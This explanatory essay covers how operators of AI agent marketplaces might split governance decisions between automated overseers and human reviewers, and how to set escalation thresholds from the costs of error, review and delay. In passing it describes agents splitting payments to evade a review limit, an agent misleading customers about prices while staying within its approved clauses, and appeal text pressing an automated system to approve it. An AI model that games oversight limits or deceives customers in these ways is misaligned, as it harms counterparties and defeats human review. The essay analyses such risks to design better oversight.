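# Dividing governance decisions between machines and people in agent economies, and testing the division

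## Agent economies and the decisions that govern them

An agent economy is a market or network in which AI agents transact with one another on behalf of people or organisations. Most of these agents combine a large language model with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out through a tool such as a browser or a payment service, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. An agent with a wallet can buy data, rent computing power, hire another agent for part of a job, or sell its own services. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses obligations to define which programs belong to the field. A simple script may qualify if it can move assets or purchase services, but a chatbot that explains a risk report does not, however sophisticated it is.

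Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a large economy of this kind to emerge without anyone planning it (*Virtual Agent Economies*, 2025). They also expect it to be permeable, meaning that trouble inside it can spread to the human economy.

Some of the infrastructure for agent payments already exists. The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare incubated, lets a program pay as part of a web request. The program asks for a resource, pays for it in a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer ties its value to a currency), and gets access once the payment is verified. Google's AP2 records the user's permission in signed "mandates", which state what the user wanted and what limits the user set, so that a merchant or a bank can later check whether the agent kept to them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides any such payment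 into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment.

Agent economies also include marketplaces. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traces how one of them settles jobs on Base, a blockchain linked to Coinbase. A client opens a job and names a provider, an expiry date and, optionally, an evaluator. The client's money goes into a shared escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds until certain conditions are met. The provider delivers the work, the evaluator may check it, and the contract then pays the provider, minus fees.

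It is hard to tell how much real business runs through these systems. Hodge, of the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, counts 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against treating the number of payments as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture payments. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive described the market as in its "early days" on the company's third-quarter earnings call. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups for the Australian government, and found that companies own many agents but rarely connect them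 to each other on purpose. Writing about governing agent economies in 2026 is therefore largely about designs and related systems, because there is little direct experience to draw on.

### Trades and governance decisions

When an agent trades, it decides what to buy, from whom and at what price. A governance decision enforces, interprets or changes the rules under which all the agents trade. The two kinds of decision are easy to confuse because a person may have to approve either one.

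ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, shows the difference between trading decisions and governance decisions. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases later within spending limits, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). In both cases, users are supervising their own shopping. If the card network froze a payment on suspicion of fraud, it would be making a governance decision, because it would be applying a rule that binds all its users. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* gives the example of an agent that refers a dilemma between cost and speed to a human. This is also a trading decision, because the agent is asking for instructions and nobody is enforcing a rule.

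The governance decisions that matter most here are holds on payments, suspensions of agents, rulings on disputes and changes to the rules.

A hold temporarily stops money from moving. In the escrow market on Base, the money is locked from the start, so the decision is when to release it. In a system that pays sellers at once, someone has to intervene to stop the transfer. A suspension shuts the agent itself out of the market, temporarily or permanently. Tomašev and colleagues mention a mild form, temporarily freezing an agent that malfunctions, and a severe one, in which regulators revoke the agent's credentials (signed digital certificates of its record or permissions) and expel it from the network.

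Rulings on disputes decide who was in the right, such as whether a seller delivered what it promised. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes leaving these rulings entirely to software. The hiring agent deposits its payment in a smart contract, the hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays. The same code therefore sets the terms, holds the money and settles disputes. This works for jobs whose completion a proof can capture, but it helps much less when a market report arrives on time and turns out to be useless. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), which otherwise supports automatic settlement, leaves both the assessment of task quality and legal responsibility outside the blockchain.

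Rule changes are different because each one affects the outcome of all later cases. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The alliance now has a payments working group that includes the major card networks, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security services for smart contracts. Visa notes that the Linux Foundation now looks after x402. Organisations run by people are therefore responsible for the rules of at least these two protocols.

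The tools for making any of these decisions are limited so far. Agentverse, a platform where agents find and hire each other, has a payment protocol and star ratings but no way to enforce the terms of service that agents agree on, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). A2A, a protocol Google developed for agents to delegate tasks to each other, comes with four official example extensions, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that none addresses governance. In practice, governance falls to whoever runs the marketplace, if anyone does. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which several organisations accept a common set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with terms of participation belongs to the second type. In a fully open environment, no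 operator can suspend an agent from the whole environment, so there are few governance decisions to divide between machines and people.

### The layered proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies*

Tomašev and colleagues give the best-known outline of such a division. Their oversight system has three layers:

1. Automated AI overseers watch the market in real time. They enforce basic rules by program and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole system.
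2. Automated adjudication systems take up what the overseers flag. They can place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather data for review.
3. Human experts review the cases that remain.

The paper proposes supporting all three with ledgers that nobody can alter afterwards and audit trails in a standard, readable form, so that a human or machine investigator can trace a bad outcome to its cause.

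The paper presents the scheme again in its recommendations, this time with two tiers. The first combines the overseers and the automatic containment into one machine tier, which may freeze an agent or quarantine a transaction. The second consists of the human reviewers. The two versions are compatible because the machines act first in both, so a hold takes effect before any person has looked at the case.

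The paper only briefly describes what the people then do. It calls the last layer "human expert review", elsewhere refers to human adjudication, and explains that the purpose is to use scarce expertise where it matters. It does not specify whether a reviewer can lift a hold or only advise, how long a hold may last while a case waits, or what happens to a case that no reviewer reaches. The owner of a frozen agent would probably care most about these details.

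The first argument for oversight at machine speed is volume. Autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a person watching in real time will often be unable to intervene. Volume is high even in today's small market. OpenZeppelin cites 75 million x402 transactions over 30 days, or about 29 per second. Most such payments are also too small to justify paying a person to check each one. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis in which more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were worth ten cents or less.

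The second reason is contagion. Automated trading programs are thought to have triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, a severe fall in the stock market. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash in an agent economy could spill over into the real one, and they want containment to start as quickly as the harm does. Stock exchanges have a blunt version of this in circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a steep fall. They also list seven places where a fault can begin, including the underlying model, the user's request, an attack by another agent, and the safeguards themselves. With so many possible causes, they argue, AI systems may have to serve as preliminary judges of other AI systems to notice problems as fast as they arise.

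Reid and colleagues reach a similar view from the deploying company's perspective. They write that oversight becomes saturated when it assumes human-paced escalation, and that a single flaw in an agent's design can appear at once in every copy of it. This second point strengthens the case for fast automatic holds, but it also counts against relying on them too heavily. If a marketplace runs a thousand copies of one AI overseer, a case that fools one of them will probably fool them all.

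*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares some authors with *Virtual Agent Economies*, seems stricter. It calls for separating the agent market from the open internet and real financial systems, and for a human to verify agents' outputs, including financial transactions, before they affect real-world systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* had called the traditional human-in-the-loop model inadequate for the speed and scale of such a market. The two positions are compatible if the market is well sealed and little crosses its boundary. But in a market like x402's, every payment moves real money, so almost everything crosses the boundary. Requiring a person to check each crossing would stop the trade, so somebody would still have to choose which ones to check.

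*Virtual Agent Economies* offers one phrase on that choice, that people should get "only the most complex, novel, or high-stakes cases". It gives no sum of money above which a case is high-stakes, no test for novelty, and no point at which the first layer should hand over to the second. The three criteria can also conflict, since a very large payment may be routine and a dispute over four cents may raise a question that no rule covers. The paper surveys design choices for a market that hardly existed when it was written, and it recommends supervised pilot programmes to find out what works. An operator who wanted to build the system would still have to set these boundaries for themselves.

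### Terms for the division

A *tier* is a class of governance decisions that an operator handles in the same way. (Reid and colleagues use the word differently, for types of deployment.) Decisions in the *machine tier* take effect without a person's approval, whether a fixed rule or an AI model produces them. Decisions in the *human tier* take effect only after a person has reviewed them. The first two layers of the DeepMind proposal differ, but both belong to the machine tier because neither requires a person to approve its decisions.

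A single case can involve both tiers. When software freezes a payment and a reviewer later rules on who should get the money, the freeze is a machine-tier decision and the ruling is a human-tier one. Counting them separately helps because an operator may be willing to automate the freeze but not the ruling.

The *boundary* is the set of conditions that separates the machine tier from the human tier, and the *routing rule* is the test that assigns each case to one or the other. The boundary is a policy that an operator can state in ordinary language, such as "novel disputes go to a person." The routing rule has to run on data the system has, so it might send a person any dispute that scores below some level of similarity to past ones. The rule can fail to match the policy in many ways.

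*Escalation* means sending a case from the machine tier to the human tier, and the *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that the system escalates. A *missed escalation* occurs when a routing rule fails to send a person a case that a person should have seen. For example, a marketplace might automatically suspend a seller's agent for issuing hundreds of identical refunds in a minute, when the cause was a fault in the marketplace's own billing system. A *needless escalation* occurs when the rule sends a person a case that the software would have handled correctly by itself, such as a duplicate charge that takes a reviewer several minutes.

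These errors are distinct from wrong decisions, since the software may correctly decide a case it should have escalated, and a person may wrongly decide a case that was properly escalated. Needless escalations are easier for an operator to find because reviewers see them and can count them. A missed escalation looks like any other automatic decision in the log, so it may go unnoticed until the suspended agent's owner complains or an auditor happens to check the case.

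### A marketplace in round numbers

In a hypothetical marketplace, agents sell data and small jobs to one another, and the operator makes 100,000 governance decisions a day. The routing rule escalates 1% of them, so the human tier gets 1,000 cases a day, or about 41.7 an hour on average, and the machine tier handles the other 99,000. Each review takes one person six minutes. Five reviewers are on duty at all hours, and cases that arrive while all five are busy wait in a queue.

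The marketplace is invented, and its numbers are round for convenience. They cover its load and staff but do not specify which cases make up the 1%.

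## What should send a decision to a person

The operator of the hypothetical marketplace still has to choose which 1,000 cases a day to send to its reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues would send people the complex, novel and high-stakes ones. That is a reasonable goal, but software can only sort cases by properties it can count, look up or estimate. Six candidates are: how much someone could lose, whether the operator can undo the decision, how soon harm would come, how clearly the rules settle the matter, how far the case differs from earlier ones, and whether it affects anyone outside the transaction.

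Designers name such properties more often than they quantify them. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) bases escalation to a person on the risk level and the amount of money involved, but leaves calibrating the thresholds to future work.

### Measuring the six properties

The size of the possible loss is the easiest criterion to start with, because every payment has an amount. A rule that sends any payment above $500 to a person takes one line of code, but an agent can easily evade it by splitting $5,000 into fifty payments of $100. All of them pass because the rule checks each payment separately and keeps no total. Losses can also build up without any cheating, as when a faulty agent overpays by five cents 100,000 times and loses $5,000.

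The remedy is to keep a running total for each agent and each owner. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a ceiling for a whole collection of agents as well as one for each member, because a limit on a single agent does not account for what the collection does together. This works only if the operator knows which agents belong together, since someone who registers every agent under a different name gets a new allowance each time.

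The amount of a payment is also a poor guide to the cost of a wrong governance decision. Suspending a seller moves no money but may cost the seller a week's income, and a rule change may cost a few cents in each of a million later cases. The operator would have to estimate these losses from the seller's usual sales or from the number of cases the new rule will cover.

A mistake does less harm if it can be undone. An operator can list its actions with a reversibility window for each, which is how long it has to undo the action before the damage grows. The operator can lift a hold on an escrow payment, but once it releases the payment, the client may get the money back only if the provider agrees. This favours letting software impose holds and taking more care over contested releases.

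Such a list describes actions and leaves out circumstances. A one-hour hold does most sellers little harm, but a seller who needed the money in that hour to pay a supplier may lose the job, and lifting the hold will not bring it back. Reversible actions can also add up to irreversible harm. If an operator freezes a thousand agents by mistake, their customers may move to another marketplace and stay there.

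The time until harm also matters, because a person can only prevent harm that has not happened yet. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled intruders moved from one machine to another inside a network in 27 seconds. They argue that a person cannot read an alert, weigh it and withdraw access that fast. The figure is second-hand and concerns break-ins, not payments, but it is still a useful comparison. A review in the hypothetical marketplace takes six minutes, more than thirteen times as long, even if the case never has to wait.

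When harm could come soon, there is therefore reason for software to freeze the payment first and leave the ruling to a reviewer, even in cases large enough to warrant a person from the start. The operator can estimate how soon harm would occur from settlement times, job expiry dates and past incidents. These estimates work badly for slow harm. If a data seller lets its quality slip a little each week, no single sale is urgent enough to trigger a review.

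A system can measure how clearly a rule settles a case by asking a language model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) note in *Think Before You Act* that a model can rule differently on the same compliance question from one run to the next, because it generates text partly by chance. This is a defect if the operator wants uniform rulings, but it helps the system choose which cases to send to a person. A case that gets three approvals and two refusals is a reasonable one to send.

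Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites a study of 3,600 medical cases in which groups of AI agents sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. Asking a model how confident it is has a similar weakness, since the model that misread the rule also produces the score. Seck's system supplements such scores with simple counts, such as the share of applicable rules it checked and the share of its sources that returned any data. These counts can reveal that the system skipped a rule, but not that it misapplied one it checked.

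A system can measure a case's novelty by turning it into a list of numbers and calculating its distance from the nearest past cases. This will miss a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary trade in every recorded respect. It will also pick up unimportant differences, such as the first payment in a new currency. In a new marketplace, every case will count as novel because there are no past cases to compare it with.

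Effects on outsiders are the hardest to measure because outsiders do not appear in the record. Suppose one agent pays another two dollars for a list of households that are away on holiday. The seller delivers on time and the escrow contract pays out. A routing rule would probably leave the case to software, because the sum is small, nobody disputes the delivery, and thousands of other data sales look the same.

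An operator can use categories as a proxy for these effects, for example by sending every sale that involves personal data to a person. This would catch many harmless sales, and it relies on sellers to label their goods honestly. Complaints from outsiders are better evidence, but they come after the harm and only from people who have worked out where it came from.

An operator who uses all six properties also has to combine them. With a weighted score, a good result on one property can offset a bad result on another, so a huge payment might go through because it looks routine. The alternative is to escalate every case that fails at least one test. If each of the six tests flags 1% of cases independently of the others, almost 6% of cases will be escalated, and the marketplace's reviewers would get about 5,850 cases a day instead of 1,000. To keep the total near 1%, each test could flag only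 about one case in 600. The operator would then set each limit based on the costs of error, review and delay.

### Rules, standards and hierarchies

The operator must also decide how much to settle before a case arises. Legal scholars treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer beforehand, for example by giving buyers a refund if data arrives more than an hour late. A standard, such as a refund for unreasonable delay, leaves the answer to whoever judges the case.

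Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did.

Drafting a rule takes work once, while judging under a standard takes work in every case, so rules save the most effort where cases are frequent and alike. Suppose a rule on late delivery takes 200 hours to research, write and test, and software then applies it with almost no further work. If a reviewer applying the standard needs six minutes per case, the rule makes up for its drafting time after 2,000 cases. A marketplace with fifty such disputes a day would reach that number in forty days. With two disputes a month it would need more than eighty years, and the operator would do better to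 let a reviewer judge each one.

Frequent cases are still poorly suited to a rule if they differ in ways that matter. Under the one-hour limit, a buyer whose own server had refused the delivery would get a refund, and a buyer who needed the data within ten minutes would not. The operator can add exceptions, but the rule then takes more work to write. Kaplow treats how detailed to be as a separate question from whether to settle the matter in advance, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

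Rules also affect behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. Software agents could check this with almost no effort if the operator published its rules in machine-readable form. Publication would also let cheats see exactly where the limits are, which is harmless for a rule on late delivery but damaging for the $500 payment threshold.

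A language model can apply a standard such as "unreasonable delay" without taking up a reviewer's time, so an operator has less reason to spend 200 hours on a rule. But using a model brings back the inconsistency that Bandara and colleagues describe, and two sellers with the same delay may get different rulings.

Economists have a related account of how firms divide up problems. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models firms in which it is costly to match a problem with someone who knows how to solve it. A natural response is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. The firm does not have to teach every worker everything, and the specialists spend little time on routine work. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a later survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that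 early empirical research on firms and economies made up of people supports many of the theory's main implications.

In an agent economy, software would take the place of the production workers in Garicano's model, and human reviewers would take the place of the specialists. A worker who cannot solve a problem usually notices and asks for help, but a language model may produce a fluent answer anyway, so the operator needs a separate way to detect cases the software cannot handle. The model sorts problems by the knowledge they require, so a very large but routine payment would stay with the software. An operator who wants a person to check such payments needs another reason, such as the damage that one rare software error could do.

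### Judgement before the case or during it

Blycha and colleagues make the strongest case for deciding in advance. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the person legally responsible for an agent approves a set of clauses that govern what it may do. Before each act, software called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against the clauses and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, forward or escalate. Only an escalation takes up the responsible person's time. They compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen later and automatically, but it is fair to attribute them to the investor.

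The main advantage of having software apply clauses that people have approved is speed. A person cannot step into a transaction that lasts milliseconds, but a clause she approved last month can still stop it. Each automatic decision also has a named person behind it, so anyone who objects to a refusal can find out who approved the clause. A further benefit, which the paper mostly leaves implicit, is that software applying a fixed clause always reaches the same verdict on the same facts.

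The design's clauses also cap the rate of escalation so that the responsible person doesn't receive too many. If agents exceed the cap, the system narrows what they may do or requires a second approver. When the person approves an act, the software executes exactly that act. Blycha and colleagues expect to add a machine-learning component that analyzes the person's past decisions. It could tighten an agent's limits or require further approval, but it could never loosen a limit by itself. If it found a type of act that the person always approved, it could propose a new clause for her to approve once. A record of escalations would then show which disputes have become common enough to justify a rule.

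The first reason to send a decision to a person is that the clauses don't cover everything. Blycha and colleagues concede this, using an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt in which an agent runs a profitable online business by dubious means. The agent could mislead customers about prices while dealing only with approved counterparties and keeping every payment below its ceiling, so neither limit would stop it. A person who read the price page might notice at once. Blycha and colleagues suggest having an AI model compare the agent's conduct with a standard written in ordinary language and escalate any mismatch. That would help if someone had included a standard on misleading prices, but the result would also depend on a model whose rulings can vary.

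People affected by a decision may also want to contest it. If a marketplace's own billing error gets a seller's agent suspended, the seller needs someone who will listen to the explanation and can lift the suspension. Knowing only who approved the suspension clause would not help the seller much.

Seck also argues, drawing on the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, that an institution's decisions are legitimate only if it can explain how it reached them, under what authority and on what basis. Seck distinguishes letting people override decisions, which corrects errors after the fact, from requiring human judgement before certain actions can happen, which can prevent errors.

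The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because speed and the chance to contest a decision matter at different times. Speed matters most when something has to be stopped. A dispute over the quality of a report can usually wait for a person, since the money is in escrow. A seller contesting a suspension needs a hearing before it becomes permanent, which may be hours after the software imposed it. So where the operator can undo a decision, software can act first and a person can hear the appeal. The argument for human approval beforehand is strongest when a decision is irreversible, because an appeal would come too late.

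The argument for software based on consistency and the argument for human approval based on legitimacy are both weaker than they first appear. A fixed clause would prevent the different rulings that two reviewers may give on identical refunds, but if the clause is badly drafted, the software will repeat the same mistake in every case it covers. An operator making 99,000 automatic decisions a day could repeat it many times before anyone complains. Human approval adds little legitimacy if the reviewer approves nearly everything after a glance. The seller would be better off with a carefully written clause and a real right of appeal.

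Blycha and colleagues have not tested their architecture and leave simulations to future work. The architecture sends escalations to the person responsible for the agent, who has an interest in the outcome, so a marketplace would have to add a neutral reviewer for disputes between two owners.

### A routing design with four tiers

Seck's system, Cognitive Core, is a complete routing design that already runs. Its main demonstration concerns appeals against health insurers that have refused to pay for a treatment. Language models work through each appeal in separate steps, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, drafting a ruling and challenging the draft. A final step reads the whole record and assigns the case to one of four tiers:

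- Automatic: the ruling takes effect without review.
- Spot check: the ruling takes effect, and people review a 10% sample of such cases.
- Gate: the system suspends the case until a reviewer with the right authority approves the ruling.
- Hold: the system also suspends the case. The only appeal that reached this tier in Seck's test contained language that pressed the system to approve it.

The machine tier includes the automatic and spot-check tiers, and the human tier includes gate and hold. A case can move up from its default tier but never down, and its tier is locked once the final step assigns it. This makes it harder for a persuasive passage in the file to prevent a review. It also means the software cannot cancel a needless escalation, so a person has to deal with it.

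The system relies heavily on ambiguity to decide which cases to send to gate, and it measures ambiguity by challenging its own drafts. In one appeal, a patient wanted surgery on two levels of the neck, but only one met the insurer's criteria. The first draft correctly approved that level alone but failed the challenge. The second draft approved both levels and also failed, so the system sent the case to gate. Seck's design also considers the stakes. It sent three appeals to gate with the correct ruling, partly because the patients risked nerve damage.

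Seck tested the system on 11 appeals from a set of 26. They included several for each possible ruling: overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective. Seck chose them to expose the failures the design is meant to prevent, such as a tendency to approve treatment whether or not the patient qualifies. For comparison, Seck gave the same cases and documents to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, using two standard prompting methods, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve.

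Seck reports that Cognitive Core got ten of the eleven appeals right, compared with six for ReAct and five for Plan-and-Solve. But the paper's results table marks two of Cognitive Core's rulings as wrong, which leaves nine correct, or 82%. Going by the same table, ReAct got five right and Plan-and-Solve four.

Seck gives more weight to the finding that Cognitive Core made no "silent errors", wrong rulings that take effect without any signal that a person should check them. Both of its wrong rulings went to gate, while the two prompting methods flagged none of theirs. However, Seck's account of the prompts mentions no option to refer a case to a person, so part of the difference may be that only Cognitive Core had an escalation step.

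The paper is also inconsistent about how many cases avoided prior review. The text lists five appeals at spot check, but the results table puts one of those at hold. By the table's count, four cases went to spot check, six to gate, one to hold and none to the automatic tier, so seven of the 11 had to wait for a person. Seck deliberately included hard cases, so this share does not estimate the escalation rate in ordinary use. It does make the absence of silent errors less impressive, because a system that picked seven of the 11 cases at random would catch both wrong rulings 38% of the time.

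The four correct rulings at spot check are also weak evidence that this tier is safe. If a quarter of all spot-check rulings were wrong, four in a row would still be correct about 32% of the time. Seck acknowledges that the test is too small for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures. The test does show that the whole mechanism can run, and that challenging a draft can expose an error that the system failed to correct.

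A marketplace would have trouble copying the design. The four appeals for which Seck gives times each took about five to eight minutes, which is acceptable for a medical appeal but much too slow for stopping a fraudulent payment. Spot-checking 10% of the 99,000 cases that the marketplace handles by machine each day would also add 9,900 reviews, almost ten times the number it escalates now. A wrong ruling among those cases would still have a 90% chance of going unchecked.

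### Limits on what an agent can stake

An operator can also reduce the need for review by limiting how much each agent can put at risk. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases that limit on how well an agent holds up under pressure in tests. One test measures whether the agent follows its instructions when they are compressed to different degrees. Another checks whether it accepts fabricated claims during a series of probing questions. A third presents ethical dilemmas with invented institutional pressure and checks whether the agent adjusts its position when the facts change.

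The agent's weakest result sets its tier. If it reaches level 4 on two tests and level 1 on the other, it gets level 1, because Baxi does not want strength in one area to hide a failure in another. Each tier has a ceiling on the total penalties the agent would owe if it broke all its open contracts. Suppose the ceiling is $100 and the agent has contracts with penalties of $40, $35 and $20. The system would refuse a fourth contract with a $10 penalty without involving a person, because the total would be $105. Since the ceiling applies to the sum, the agent cannot get around it by splitting a large commitment into small ones.

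Test scores lose value over time in this scheme. If the system reduced them by 1% a day, an agent with a score of 0.80 would fall below a threshold of 0.70 in about two weeks and would need a new test to keep its tier. Random audits, more frequent in the higher tiers, are meant to catch agents that deteriorate sooner. Any change to the underlying model cancels the certificate. If one agent delegates work to another, the two together may do only what the weaker one is allowed to do.

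Seck's Cognitive Core has to recognise a doubtful case when it comes in, whereas Baxi's system only has to add up penalties and compare the total with a ceiling. A missed escalation would then do limited damage, so the operator could leave more cases to the machine tier. Testing the agents also takes work, but the operator can schedule it without holding up individual transactions.

Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can never exceed its ceiling, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that the system enforces the ceiling. Whether the test scores predict how agents behave in real trade is an empirical question. Baxi relies on his own earlier studies of seven to nine models per test, in which the scores were largely unrelated to one another and to ordinary measures of capability. This supports using the weakest score instead of an average, but does not show that agents with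 high scores cause fewer losses.

The scheme also excludes any task that software cannot verify. It could cover the delivery of a file in a specified format, but not a judgement on whether a market report was useful, so it would leave out many of the disputes that most need a person. The ceilings also have gaps. An owner with a hundred agents, each limited to $100, can still put $10,000 at risk unless the operator adds a collective ceiling like the one Blycha and colleagues propose. And because the system counts only contractual penalties, harm to outsiders does not use up an agent's allowance, and an agent in the lowest paid tier could still sell the list of empty houses for two dollars.

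## Setting the threshold from the costs of error, review and delay

Baxi's ceilings limit what an agent can lose, but the operator still has to decide which rulings a person should check. A sensible starting point is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The basic rule

Suppose the software has drafted a ruling that has a probability *p* of being right. A wrong ruling costs *w*, and a review costs *r*. If the ruling takes effect without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the chance of an error times its cost. If the case goes to a reviewer who answers instantly and is never wrong, the cost is just *r*. So the operator should escalate when

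(1 − *p*)*w* > *r*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *r*/*w*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, prove that 1 − *r*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the estimates of *p* are accurate.

A reviewer paid $50 an hour who spends six minutes on a case costs $5. If a wrong ruling would cost $500, the threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 99%. A ruling with a 98% chance of being right has an expected loss of $10, so a $5 check is worthwhile. At 99.5%, the expected loss is $2.50, and the check costs more than it saves.

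The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong ruling. If a review costs $5 and a wrong ruling costs $10, the threshold drops to 50%. If a wrong ruling costs less than $5, the review isn't worth paying for, even when the software is certain to be wrong. Reviewing a ten-cent payment would therefore make sense only if a wrong ruling could cost far more than the payment.

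The cost of an error also depends on the kind of error. Mistakenly freezing a payment for an hour might cost the seller $20, while mistakenly releasing a fraudulent one might cost the client $500. If a review costs $5, the software could freeze a payment without review whenever it is at least 75% likely to be right, but it would need to be at least 99% likely to be right to release one.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

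The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters, and gave a weight to each type of error, to rejections and to correct answers. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a case and how the error rate relates to the rejection rate.

Later papers set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of a rejection to *c*. The machine should then answer only if its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − *c*, which is the same threshold as before with *c* in place of *r*/*w*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise rejects the case. Because probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to a yes,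 an operator needs good estimates near the threshold but can tolerate rough ones elsewhere.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejecting a case but does not specify what happens to the case afterwards. Research on "learning to defer" also accounts for the person who receives it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if consulting the expert has no cost and all errors have the same cost, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. The system may therefore have to defer a case on which the machine is 95% accurate and keep one on which it is 70% accurate, because the expert is more accurate than the machine on the first and less accurate on the second.

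Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the machine and the deferral rule together. In their example, a human expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, while a simple model could learn only the smaller group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. Training it with the deferral rule can let it specialise in the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. Similarly, a marketplace that sends all disputes about quality to people does not need software that is good at judging quality.

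### A slow reviewer who is sometimes wrong

Real reviewers take time and make mistakes. Let *d* be the cost of the delay to the case, and *h* the probability that the ruling is still wrong after review. A review now costs *r* + *d* + *hw* on average, so the operator should escalate when

(1 − *p*)*w* > *r* + *d* + *hw*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *h* − (*r* + *d*)/*w*.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but does not include a separate term for delay. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on how often reviewers err.

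Suppose an error still costs $500 and a review $5, but delay adds $2 and the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong. The reviewer's errors cost an average of $10 per case, which brings the total cost of a review to $17. The threshold falls from 99% to 1 − 17/500, or 96.6%, so a ruling with a 98% chance of being right no longer goes to a person. The reviewer is also right 98% of the time, so reviewing that ruling would cost the operator $7 in labour and delay without improving accuracy.

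Under the extended rule, the threshold can never exceed 1 − *h*, which here is 98%, however expensive errors become. Under the basic rule it approaches 100%, reaching 99.99% when an error costs $50,000. The extended rule has a limit because replacing a ruling that is 99% likely to be right with one that is 98% likely to be right makes an error more likely, whatever the stakes. An operator who wants people to decide the largest cases to improve accuracy therefore has to give those cases to better reviewers, or to more than one.

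The operator should estimate *h* from the cases it would escalate. A reviewer who errs on 2% of all disputes may err on 10% of the difficult ones, which would lower the threshold for those cases to 88.6%. The delay cost *d* also varies with how long the case waits and whether the software has frozen a single payment or suspended the seller in the meantime.

### When reviewer time is short

The formula can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose that 1,500 of the marketplace's 100,000 daily cases fall below 96.6%, but the operator has planned for only 1,000 reviews. One solution is to add a price *k* to each review and raise it until only 1,000 cases qualify. If *k* is then $8, a review costs $25 in the calculation and the threshold falls to 95%.

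The $8 is what economists call a shadow price. Nobody pays it, but it represents the value of the reviewer's time to the other cases that need it. The delay cost *d* covers harm to the case under review, and *k* covers the cost to those other cases. A case at exactly 95% has an expected loss of $25 and costs $17 to review before counting the $8, so reviewing it would save $8. The operator gives up only reviews that would each have saved less than that.

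If all errors cost the same, the price only moves the threshold. If their costs differ, the order in which cases go to review also changes. Suppose one ruling is 90% likely to be right and an error would cost $100. Reviewing it would save $1 on average, after subtracting $7 for labour and delay and $2 for reviewer error. Another ruling is 97% likely to be right, but an error would cost $5,000. Reviewing it would save $43 on average, after subtracting the same $7 and $100 for reviewer error. At a price of $8, only the second ruling goes to a person, although the software is more likely to be right about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the priority of a review should depend on the chance that the answer is wrong, the impact of an error, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. When reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking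 by review value nearly tied with ranking by risk on one of the paper's measures and did better on another. That advantage depends on the paper's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on.

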